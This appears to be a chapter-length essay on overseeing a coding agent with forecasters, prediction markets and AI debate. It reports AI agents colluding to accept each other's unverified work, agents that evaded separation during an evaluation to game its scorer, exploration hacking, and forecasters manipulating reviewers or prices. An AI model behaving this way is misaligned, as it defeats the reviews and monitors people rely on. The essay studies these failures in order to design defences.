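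The company may also be able to get forecasts of better reviews than it usually buys. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) labels each training example with a description of the evaluator, then asks the trained model to behave as if a stricter evaluator were judging it. In one test, a model had to say whether a user's answers to simple additions were correct, but its training also rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. It accepted 47.9 percent of wrong answers when trained without labels, and 21.6 percent when trained with labels describing how easily each evaluator could be swayed and then asked to behave as if its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all. Three of the nine training runs with labels failed to improve the model. In a second test, on political even-handedness, the method raised the score from 50 to 65 percent, but the model had scored 82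 percent before it was trained on biased examples.

The company could label each verdict with the length of the review and the number of reviewers, then ask for a forecast of the verdict a three-person panel would reach in 40 hours. It could check those forecasts by occasionally convening such a panel. If it asked for the verdict of a panel with 4,000 hours, it would have no way to check the forecast.

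### Lost practice and shifting standards

Reviewers may become worse at the job as AI systems take over more of it. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. That study covered four Polish clinics that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the procedures they did without the software. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the drop.

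Christiano thought one overseer could stay in practice by reviewing decisions from many machines. At 100 five-hour reviews a day, the company would keep about 63 engineers busy full time, and they would get plenty of practice at reviewing. If it did one review a day and rotated the work among 60 engineers, each would do one every two months. In either case, engineers who no longer write code may gradually lose the knowledge that makes them good reviewers.

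Reviewers' standards can also change while their skills stay the same. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants, or 37.5 percent, looked for different things when code was labeled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less looked for errors in logic. One test manager paid little attention to code with the AI label unless there was time to spare. If trust in AI grows, reviewers may stop looking for the most serious errors.

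A forecaster that keeps learning will follow such a change. Suppose reviewers reject 10 percent of actions in the first year and only 5 percent in the second, although the agent's work is no better. The forecaster predicts more approvals and stays accurate, and the company sees a rising approval rate. To detect the change, the company could include five previously reviewed actions in each day's 100 reviews without telling the reviewers which ones they are. After 100 days it would have 500 repeated reviews. If reviewers originally rejected 50 of those actions and now reject 25, their standards have almost certainly loosened.

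But some changes in standards are legitimate. In a discussion under a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a commenter argued that a review committee is a physical system, so an AI that can predict it accurately makes its meetings unnecessary. The commenter added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one. Sophie Bridgers replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and keep checking because human values change. The company can use the repeated reviews to detect that its standards have changed, but people have to decide whether the change is legitimate.

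### Forecasts that change the verdict

A reviewer who sees the forecast may give it some weight. Suppose she would approve a certain action 60 percent of the time if she worked alone, but moves halfway towards any forecast *p* that she sees. The chance of approval is then

0.3 + 0.5p

and the forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule works out to

0.7 + 0.1p

The forecaster scores highest by reporting 1. The reviewer then approves 80 percent of the time and the forecaster scores 0.80, whereas if it reported 0.6, the reviewer would approve 60 percent of the time and it would score 0.76. Reporting 1 also leads the software to allow an action it should have blocked. The scoring rule normally rewards honesty, but here it rewards exaggeration because the forecast affects the reviewer's decision.

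*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a forecast as correct if it equals the probabilities that hold after it is made. If a reviewer's probability of approving is 0.3 plus half the forecast she sees, the only correct forecast is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If she adopted whatever forecast she saw, every forecast would be correct, and a forecast of 0 or 1 would always earn a perfect score. The accuracy figures would not show that the forecast was self-fulfilling. Forecasts can also be self-defeating. If a reviewer always approved when the forecast was below 0.5 and always rejected otherwise, no forecast could be correct.

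A forecaster trained on verdicts is less prone to exaggerate than one that works for payment. Each training step treats the verdict as fixed and moves the forecast towards it, so with the half-influenced reviewer the forecasts settle at 0.6. But if the reviewer adopts every forecast, the verdict always matches the forecast, so training leaves the forecaster's initial opinion unchanged.

### Keeping forecasts away from the reviewer

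The basic scheme already hides the forecast until the reviewer has given a verdict. The company also has to hide whether the action went ahead. Actions go ahead only if their forecast is at least 0.95, so a reviewer who knows that the deletion happened also knows roughly what the forecaster thought. Hiding the forecast is harder in a public market, where a reviewer can look up the price.

Hiding everything also deprives reviewers of useful evidence, such as the name of a program that still reads the table. The company could pass on the evidence without the forecasts and opinions, as the organisers did for Van Nostrand, but one-sided evidence can still steer a reviewer. Showing only the number isn't safe either, since a number alone swayed the half-influenced reviewer.

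A better arrangement is to ask the reviewer for two verdicts, one before she sees the forecasters' evidence and one after. The company would score the forecasts against the first and use the second to decide whether to undo the action. The forecasters would then gain nothing by swaying the reviewer, but they would also earn nothing for evidence that changed her mind, so the company would have to pay for that evidence separately. If the company scores forecasts against the second verdict instead, it should at least withhold the evidence in a random half of the reviews. After 1,000 reviews with the evidence and 1,000 without, it could detect a difference in approval rates of about 3 percentage points.

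Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle goes further by withholding the answer from everyone. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried that a very capable oracle could manipulate people through its answers, so they designed one that earns a reward only if nobody reads its answer.

1. The oracle gives its answer, *o*, to a question about some future quantity, *F*.
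2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

If *E* is the event that the answer is erased, the oracle does best by reporting E[*F* | *E*], the value of *F* it expects if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by persuading a reader, because it gets no reward when someone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the answer's effect on the world to the oracle's reward.

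People do read most of the answers, though, and their reactions can make those answers wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if its predictions weren't published, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For example, it predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

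This hardly matters for reviews, because the company wants to know what a reviewer would conclude without having seen the forecast. As Dai pointed out, an erasure is just the selection of a case for training. The review scheme also needs only a weaker form of erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke have to hide the answer from everyone because anyone's reaction might change the outcome, whereas the company's software can act on the forecast as long as the reviewer learns neither the forecast nor the result. The company would need full erasure for a question such as whether a redesign will reduce failures over six months, because anyone who acts on the forecast can affect the answer. It would then have to make a small share of such decisions without consulting the forecast.

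*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the oracle's model of the world. Nobody has to discard real answers, but the forecasts depend on how accurately that model represents a world without those answers.

Both the full design and the company's version can fail if there are several forecasters. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after erasing the first one's answer, because the first may then predict a world that the second has influenced. A commenter on Dai's post raised the same problem for groups that build their own oracles and don't coordinate their erasures. Suppose the company hides its own forecast but lets engineers use a code-review tool that rates each change for risk. The forecaster will learn to predict verdicts that the tool has influenced, and if both use the same underlying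 model, the reviewer will still see that model's assessment. The company must therefore hide every such rating from the reviewer until she has given her first verdict.

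## Manipulation and collusion

Suppose the firm that built the coding agent also supplies one of the forecasters. The coding company pays this firm $100 for each task the agent finishes. One task requires an action that the forecaster estimates has a 0.55 chance of approval. If the forecaster reports 0.95 instead, the software allows the action and the firm collects its $100.

### What a false forecast costs

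Under the quadratic rule, a report that is off by Δ lowers the expected score by Δ². The company pays *B* dollars per unit of score, and only when it reviews the action, so the lie costs the forecaster an average of

qBΔ²

With *q* = 0.1 percent, *B* = $4,000 and Δ = 0.4, that is 64 cents. To make the lie cost more than the $100 it brings in, the company would need

B > 100 / (0.001 × 0.4²) = $625,000

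The forecasters would then cost the company about $3.1 million a day, even if it paid only for improvement over a baseline. The cost would be the same in a market that refunds bets on unreviewed actions.

Raising payments as reviews become rarer keeps the deterrent constant but doesn't make it cheaper. If the company pays *b*/*q* per unit of score, a lie costs *b*Δ² on average at any review rate. To deter this lie, *b* must exceed $625, so the payment on a reviewed action must again exceed $625,000 per unit.

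Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, studied groups whose members forecast the effects of public projects and then vote on which to build. They combined scaled payments with forecasting rewards that grow with the group's size. They proved that members can then gain almost nothing by misreporting, even if they favour one of the projects. The proof assumes that each member's stake is small compared with the total benefit, which is more plausible for a town choosing a park than for a company with one main supplier.

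In a market, other traders can also correct a manipulated price. A trader that moves the price back from 0.95 to 0.55 expects to earn the 64 cents that the manipulator loses. That would cover 20 cents of research, but only if the trader already knows which actions are worth examining. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, modelled a market in which other traders don't know which price the manipulator wants. A less predictable manipulator can make prices more accurate on average, because informed trading becomes more profitable and more traders become informed. But the firm with $100 at stake could afford to push the price back up about 150 times, and it needs to succeed only once, just before the software acts.

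Paid reviews are a cheaper deterrent. Yeung and colleagues let anyone who thinks a price is wrong pay for a jury evaluation. If a trader could force a review of the disputed action for $500, its bet against the false price would earn an average of *B*Δ², or $640, instead of 64 cents. The manipulator would lose that amount, so a 16 percent chance of a challenge is enough to make the lie unprofitable without raising *B* above $4,000.

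A challenge costs more than it earns when the distortion Δ is below about 0.35, so the firm could still raise a forecast from 0.60 to 0.95. *B* would have to be $50,000 to make a distortion of 0.1 worth challenging. The company would also have to settle each challenge as a separate bet between the two traders, because challenged actions are not a random sample.

### Experiments on manipulated markets

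Much of the older evidence suggests that prices recover after manipulation. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which the economist Colin Camerer placed large random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) cites laboratory markets from 2006 in which the other traders expected biased bids and discounted them, so prices stayed as accurate as before.

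Rasooly and Rozzi's own field experiment found much longer-lasting effects. It used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where winnings could go to charity. They placed bets to raise the price by 5 percentage points in a random third of the markets and to lower it by 5 in another third, and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered prices began at 10 points and shrank to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

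Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the busier half, a third of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17 percent in the other half. When the same question was also on Metaculus, another forecasting site, 47 percent of the gap closed, compared with 23 percent otherwise, though chance could explain that difference. These results fit Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that traders partly treat the price as information, so a false price changes what they believe. In a follow-up that pushed prices by 4 points in 110 real-money markets, prices also partly recovered. Each push cost less than $16 on average.

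Recovery over days doesn't help the coding company, because its software acts on a price within seconds. Its markets would also have fewer traders. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than 10, and the average market in their sample had 27, but a routine table deletion might attract one or none. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* reports online experiments in which bets on rejected options were void. Traders manipulated prices only when they were alone, could move the price far enough and knew, or had strong reason to think, that the price would settle the decision. Adding a second trader eliminated the manipulation. The company might therefore get some protection by guaranteeing that at least two independent forecasters examine every action, though an AI forecaster may calculate the risk more coolly than the people in the experiments did.

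*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that strictly limit each trader's bets, and that well-funded traders can keep a price out of line with the evidence for meaningful periods. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) also presents laboratory evidence against the view that markets withstand manipulation.

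Traders in rarely settled markets may also see that a price is wrong and not bother to correct it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets? (2026)* simulated this with language models as traders. Only 16.9 percent took part when settlement was far off, compared with 74.9 percent when it was near. Paying interest on their bets raised participation to 61.6 percent. This result applies directly to Hanson's 30-year markets on research papers. The coding company could refund bets within days, so interest would matter less there than the tiny expected profit from each correction.

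Manipulation can also do harm by making people ignore useful prices. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2019), manipulators made prices less informative, but decision-makers could still have gained by following them. Many ignored the prices or even acted against them. The journal version adds that suspicion of manipulation led to worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. Software with a fixed threshold has the opposite fault, since it responds to a manipulated price as it would to any other.

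### Making a forecast come true

A trader can also profit by changing the outcome. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that prediction markets reward people for causing unlikely events. If the market gives an event a 1 percent chance, a token that pays $1 if it happens costs one cent. Someone who can cause the event gets back 100 times their stake, while someone who can prevent it earns about 1 percent by betting against it. Demski worried that surprising acts of destruction are easier to carry out than surprising acts of creation.

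In the company's markets, the unlikely event is usually a rejection. Suppose the price of approval is 0.99 and the market maker uses the logarithmic rule with *b* = $100. A trader that bets the price down to almost zero and then gets the reviewer to reject the action earns about $460, while one that bets on approval and ensures it earns $1. If nobody can tell which actions will be reviewed, the $460 averages out to 46 cents per action. But a trader that learns the result of the draw can concentrate on the actions that will be reviewed. The company should therefore lock each proposal when the agent submits it, and keep the result of the draw secret until the reviewer has given a verdict.

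Demski suggested reducing the return on long shots by making bettors put down extra money. In one version, a bet on an event with probability *p* costs 1 − *p* and pays 2 − 2*p* if the event happens or 1 − 2*p* if it doesn't. For a 1 percent event, the bettor puts down 99 cents and gets back $1.98 or 98 cents. Someone who can force the event doubles their money, whatever *p* is. But the profit per bet is still 99 cents, so the change limits only people who are short of cash. It also lowers the return on honestly predicting rare disasters, which is the research the company most needs.

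The people who decide the verdict have the easiest way to change it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly (2014)* models two traders whose own votes settle the market. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, extended the problem to many traders, some of whom later serve as judges, and proposed several protections:

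- The organisers assign judges to a market only after trading closes, so nobody can target a market knowing that they will judge it. A judge may still turn out to hold tokens in it, which the other protections allow for.
- Each token pays the fraction of judges who vote yes. With five judges, one vote changes a $1 token's value by 20 cents instead of possibly the whole dollar.
- A trading fee keeps prices away from 0 and 1. With a 2 percent fee, buying at $0.99 costs more than the token could ever pay. Tokens on the other side therefore never become almost free, and a judge with a limited budget can hold only so many.

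The fees also fund payments to judges who agree with a randomly chosen colleague. Freeman and colleagues proved that honest voting is then an equilibrium if the question is clear enough and no judge has bet too much.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) responds to a false settlement on Polymarket, a large betting site. In March 2025, about $7 million had been traded there on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Holders of a digital token voted to settle the market as if Ukraine had agreed, though no qualifying agreement existed. The paper proposes that voters put up deposits at least as large as anyone could gain from a false result. Anyone could then post a bond to have a more trusted body check the vote, and voters found to be wrong would lose their deposits. In simulations using past Polymarket data, with mid-range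 assumptions about the cost of checking, rewards of about $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99 percent of the disputed markets that the system accepted. The company could use its most thorough panel as the trusted body, but this wouldn't protect against mistakes that the panel shares.

Polymarket also provides the clearest evidence of traders moving an outcome. Its five-minute Bitcoin contracts paid out according to whether the price rose over the five minutes. Dai and colleagues found that net Bitcoin orders on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds rose by about 50 percent after these contracts launched. They classed the tenth of contracts with the most unusual late orders as manipulated. When late orders in these contracts went against a side with at least a 90 percent chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal contracts. They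 identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million from the manipulated contracts and broke even on the others.

In August 2026, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, and late orders stopped deciding outcomes. Accounts that had made $7.4 million on manipulated contracts in the 79 days before the switch made $8,000 in the 79 days after. Dai and colleagues picked those accounts for their earlier profits, so their profits would probably have fallen anyway, but hardly by 99.9 percent. The coding company could similarly settle bets on the average verdict of several reviewers, so that influencing one of them has less effect.

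When the company raises payments to protect the price, the verdict becomes harder to protect. At $4,000 per unit of score, a forecaster that reported 0.95 earns $3,600 more if the reviewer approves than if the reviewer rejects. At $625,000 per unit, the difference is $562,500, which would pay for a large bribe. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) mentions payment schemes that remove forecasters' incentives to take harmful actions, but with *n* forecasters these may cost up to *n* times as much. If reviewers see the forecasts, forecasters may be able to influence the verdict without bribing anyone. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed in a model with audits that strictly proper rules don't stop forecasters from changing outcomes through their forecasts, and built a class of rules that does.

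### Many entries from one forecaster

A contest that pays only for the best entry rewards a forecaster for entering many guesses. Suppose the company gives a prize for the best score on three reviewed deletions, each with a 0.9 chance of approval. A forecaster could submit four entries, one that predicts with certainty that all three will be approved and three that each predict with certainty that a different one will be rejected and the other two approved. There is a 97 percent chance that one of these entries will be perfect and beat an honest entry of 0.9 for each deletion. If the company then adopts the winning model, it will be using a model that reports only 0 or 1.

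More reviews make this harder. With 20 deletions, the 21 entries that predict at most one rejection would include a perfect one only 39 percent of the time. Deep Funding dealt with the problem by moving to a market, where entrants have to bet money on the forecasts in each entry and lose it if the forecasts are bad.

Someone who trades more than once in a market can still mislead others and then profit from correcting them. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions (2018)* offers a rule that pays each forecaster the lowest of her scores, so a further forecast can only reduce her expected pay. Forecasters then have no reason to report promptly, and those who report early may never pass on what they learn later. The rule also depends on knowing which forecasts come from the same forecaster. A firm can run thousands of copies of one model, so the company should apply any such limit to each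 firm rather than to each account.

### Forecasters that agree on what to report

Forecasters that disagree can take money from the company at no risk. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that strictly proper rules always allow this if forecasters with different beliefs can cooperate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology (2024)* gives an example with beliefs of 40, 50 and 90 percent. If all three forecasters report their average, 0.6, their total quadratic score rises whatever the verdict is:

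| Verdict | Total if honest | Total if all report 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| Reject | 1.78 | 1.92 |

At $4,000 per unit, the three forecasters together gain $560 on every reviewed action. Any shared report from 0.546 to 0.637 guarantees them a profit. A company that averages their forecasts gets the same 0.6 either way, but it no longer learns which forecaster to trust.

*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free (2021)* presents strictly proper payments that prevent forecasters from guaranteeing themselves a profit by agreeing on what to report. They could still agree on reports that each expected to gain from on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage (2024)* presents payments that prevent this too.

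The company could also pay forecasters only for beating each other, so that their payments always add up to zero. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proved that such competition removes the incentive to steer a decision-maker towards predictable actions. In a simple simulation, it could also undo manipulation that forecasters had already learned. Even if all the forecasters conspire, they can't extract anything from the company as a group. But a few can still conspire against the rest, and payments that add up to zero can't cover the forecasters' total research costs.

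### AI agents that approve each other's work

AI models can fall into a kind of collusion that nobody planned. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game by Shi and colleagues in which two AI agents each do a task and check the other's work, over ten rounds. The rule is to accept work only after reading its complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so they must reject everything to follow the rule. After each round, the agents learn whether the work was correct. Across ten models, agents began accepting each other's work without the complete log in 93.6 percent of games.

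The feedback explains why. In Luo and colleagues' version, 87 percent of the work was correct, so an agent that followed the rule was usually told that it had judged wrongly. Agents wrote notes to themselves loosening the rule, then accepted the work. To cancel this incentive, an extra penalty for accepting bad work would have to be more than 11 times the ordinary reward, or, by the same formula, more than 60 times if 97 percent of the work were correct.

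Luo and colleagues instead trained agents with rewards that depended on whether the log had arrived. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted unread work fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent, with no detectable loss of performance on the agents' own tasks. A trained agent also kept to the rule when its partner was untrained. A simple text comparison could show whether a log had arrived, but the company has no similarly simple way to check whether a forecaster has investigated an action properly.

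Unlike these agents, a forecaster that reports probabilities can be honest about its uncertainty. Without the log, it can report a 0.87 probability of approval, and the 0.95 threshold blocks the action. But if reviewers approve 97 percent of the agent's work, a forecaster that knows nothing else can report 0.97 for every action. Its forecasts will be accurate on average, and every action will pass the threshold.

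Once agents begin to collude, it is hard to make them stop. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a similar game with pairs of GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents, and changed the conditions after each pair had begun to collude. When he told the agents that rewards had stopped, both agents in a pair still accepted unverified work in 56, 97 and 100 percent of rounds, respectively. Penalties had no significant effect, and a message naming the violation reduced collusion sharply only in GPT-6-Luna.

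Replacing one agent with a fresh one ended the collusion only while rewards were off. With rewards on, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the new agent was a different model. Wiping both agents' memories or letting the full logs through ended it every time. With the full logs, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This is a reason for the company to use a forecaster that starts each case with no memory of the agent and can see all the evidence it needs. However, the forecaster could still learn to collude through training, which is also a kind of memory.

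Some coordination is more deliberate. Luo and colleagues recount a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a security evaluation found a way to exchange messages and together broke into another company's systems. An independent investigation found that the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass unsolvable tasks.

Reading a model's internal activity might reveal such plans, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read? (2026)* found that existing detectors mostly pick up whether someone told an agent to collude. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had received that instruction and no honest agent had. The paper therefore adds agents that receive the instruction and refuse, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising the instruction.

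### Shared blind spots

Forecasters can make the same mistakes without communicating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. When one model judged others, it overrated the less accurate ones, especially those from its own developer, because it shared their errors. This is a reason to choose a forecaster from a different developer than the agent's, even if nobody intends to cheat.

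Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent if their errors had been independent. Cleverer ways of combining votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9 percent of the time.

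Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

Applied to two forecasters that miss bad actions, it gives:

| Misses by each forecaster | Correlation | Bad actions that both miss |
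|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% and 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

The correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. With that method, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower between families (8.9 percent) than within them (9.8 percent). With another method, mixing families was slightly worse. As the last row of the table suggests, the company may gain more from a better second forecaster than from one that differs more from the first.

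Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human reviews. The company could ask two forecasters separately whether a deletion will break a program and whether it will leave every program working. If both forecasters say yes to both questions, they share an error, because the two answers can't both be right. The test misses errors where both forecasters give the same wrong answer without contradicting themselves, and forecasters trained to be consistent will mostly make errors of that kind.

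### Telling coordination from shared error

Coordination between forecasters and shared blind spots look the same in the company's records. In both cases, several forecasters give an action a high chance of approval, and the reviewer rejects it. Two tests can help the company tell them apart. If the error disappears when engineers wipe the forecasters' memories and cut off their communication, contact between the forecasters probably caused it. If a forecaster rates the same proposal higher when it carries the name of its own developer's agent, the forecaster is favouring that agent. Neither test is conclusive, because copies of one model can reach the same plan without communicating and may recognise each other's style.

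Conspiracy and shared error need different remedies. Rewards for exposing wrong prices work against a conspiracy, since any member or outsider who knows the truth can collect the $640 from a challenge. They do nothing about an error that every forecaster shares, because nobody knows the price is wrong. They may also fail against copies of one model that pursue a common aim at the expense of their separate scores.

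Using forecasters from different developers gives potential challengers separate interests, which may matter more than the small reduction in shared errors. The company should also avoid judging an agent with a forecaster from the same developer, and hide from forecasters which agent made each proposal. Random reviews can reveal wrong forecasts caused by collusion or shared errors, as long as the reviewers don't rely on the same models.

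## Debate, market making and recursive reward modelling

Even an accurate forecaster reproduces the reviewer's systematic mistakes. Debate and recursive reward modelling use AI to help the reviewer make fewer of them. Market making trains a forecaster to predict what a person would conclude after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

### Two models and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. The judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins.

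Suppose the coding agent proposes deleting the table that only the January tax program uses. One model argues that the deletion is safe because the table's name appears nowhere in the code. The other replies that the tax program assembles the name as it runs, and quotes the line that does it. When the first model claims the company replaced that program last year, the second points to a schedule entry that will run it on 3 January. The judge only has to check one line of code and one schedule entry. If that takes half an hour, the company's $50,000 a day pays for 1,000 judged debates instead of 100 five-hour reviews.

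Debate relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model does best by being honest, because its opponent would expose a falsehood. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents competed to convince it. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

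Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. If two models give different totals for a million invoices, the first can state the total for each half, and the second can pick the half to dispute. After 20 such steps, the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge can look up.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a judge needs to read. One debater writes down the result of every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. For a computation with about a million simple yes-or-no steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the disputed step and three more to check its result against its two inputs. They proved that for any question that debates of reasonable length can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's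 length. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. In an argument about a company's software, a single step could take an engineer an hour to check.

### Forecasting the judge

If people judged a half-hour debate for each of the agent's 100,000 actions, it would cost $5 million a day. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the judge's decisions and letting it decide most debates. They expected this model to need less ability than the debaters, and therefore less data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. To measure the model's accuracy, they would show the same debates to it and to a person.

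This is the basic scheme with debates as the items under review, except that the company also has to choose how much the forecaster sees. Irving and colleagues use debates for training, and a trained model can answer without one. A forecaster that reads only the agent's proposal is cheap to run, but it has to predict what a debate would uncover. If it reads the debate, it no longer has to do this, because the debate reveals the schedule entry. Holding the debates would cost another $50,000 a day, at 50 cents each. The company could save money by holding debates only when the first forecast is close to the threshold, but those debates wouldn't catch the forecaster's confident mistakes.

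### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can sometimes win with an argument that nobody can refute in time. Suppose it claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows its opponent that the number is not prime, so at least one of the million claims must be false. But finding a false one would require factoring the number, which no publicly known method can do in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate this problem, which researchers call obfuscated arguments.

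The judge could run the same quick test on the number, but most questions can't be checked so quickly. A model could defend a large change to the company's software with 10,000 small claims, one of them false. If neither debater can find the false claim, a judge who checks one claim at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

Prover-estimator debate changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Suppose the estimator can determine that one of 100 subclaims is false, but not which one. It gives each a probability of 0.99. To win, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, which it can't do if it can't identify the false subclaim either.

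This works only for conclusions that don't depend on small changes in the probabilities. A conclusion that needs all 100 subclaims to be true does depend on them. If the subclaims are independent, lowering each probability from 1 to 0.99 reduces the chance that all of them are true to 37 percent. The protocol gives no answer in these cases, which is safe but not much use if such cases are common. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits prover-estimator debate with progress on obfuscated arguments and presents a further protocol.

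### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for the UK AI Security Institute. Their example is a slightly superhuman AI system that does research for an AI company inside a data centre with no outside connection. The company would have to defend four claims:

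1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids trying out winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and don't know how to rule it out reliably. The second claim requires judges without serious systematic errors and a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments.

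The judge in Buhl and colleagues' design is a simulated human, so it forecasts human verdicts. A company using this design would need evidence that people judge debates well, and separate evidence that the simulation matches those people. Random human reviews can provide only the second. Buhl and colleagues worry most about a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps colluding with the system it judges.

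The fourth claim would be hard for the coding company to defend. Twenty errors a day might be tolerable in a sealed data centre that the company regularly resets, but not in a live system if one of them deletes the only backup of customer data. For important outputs, Buhl and colleagues would hold several debates and use the output only if it passes all of them. As with a panel of reviewers, this helps much less if the debates all miss the same faults. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet.

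### How well debate has worked

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words each. The human judges were not experts, and about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. The share who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time. That group's accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

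The 16-point improvement probably overstates how much better debate is, because the two groups started from different levels. The debate group finished only 9 points ahead, and its judges were still wrong 42 percent of the time. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When judges answered a question about a related claim instead of the one in the debate, the improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance.

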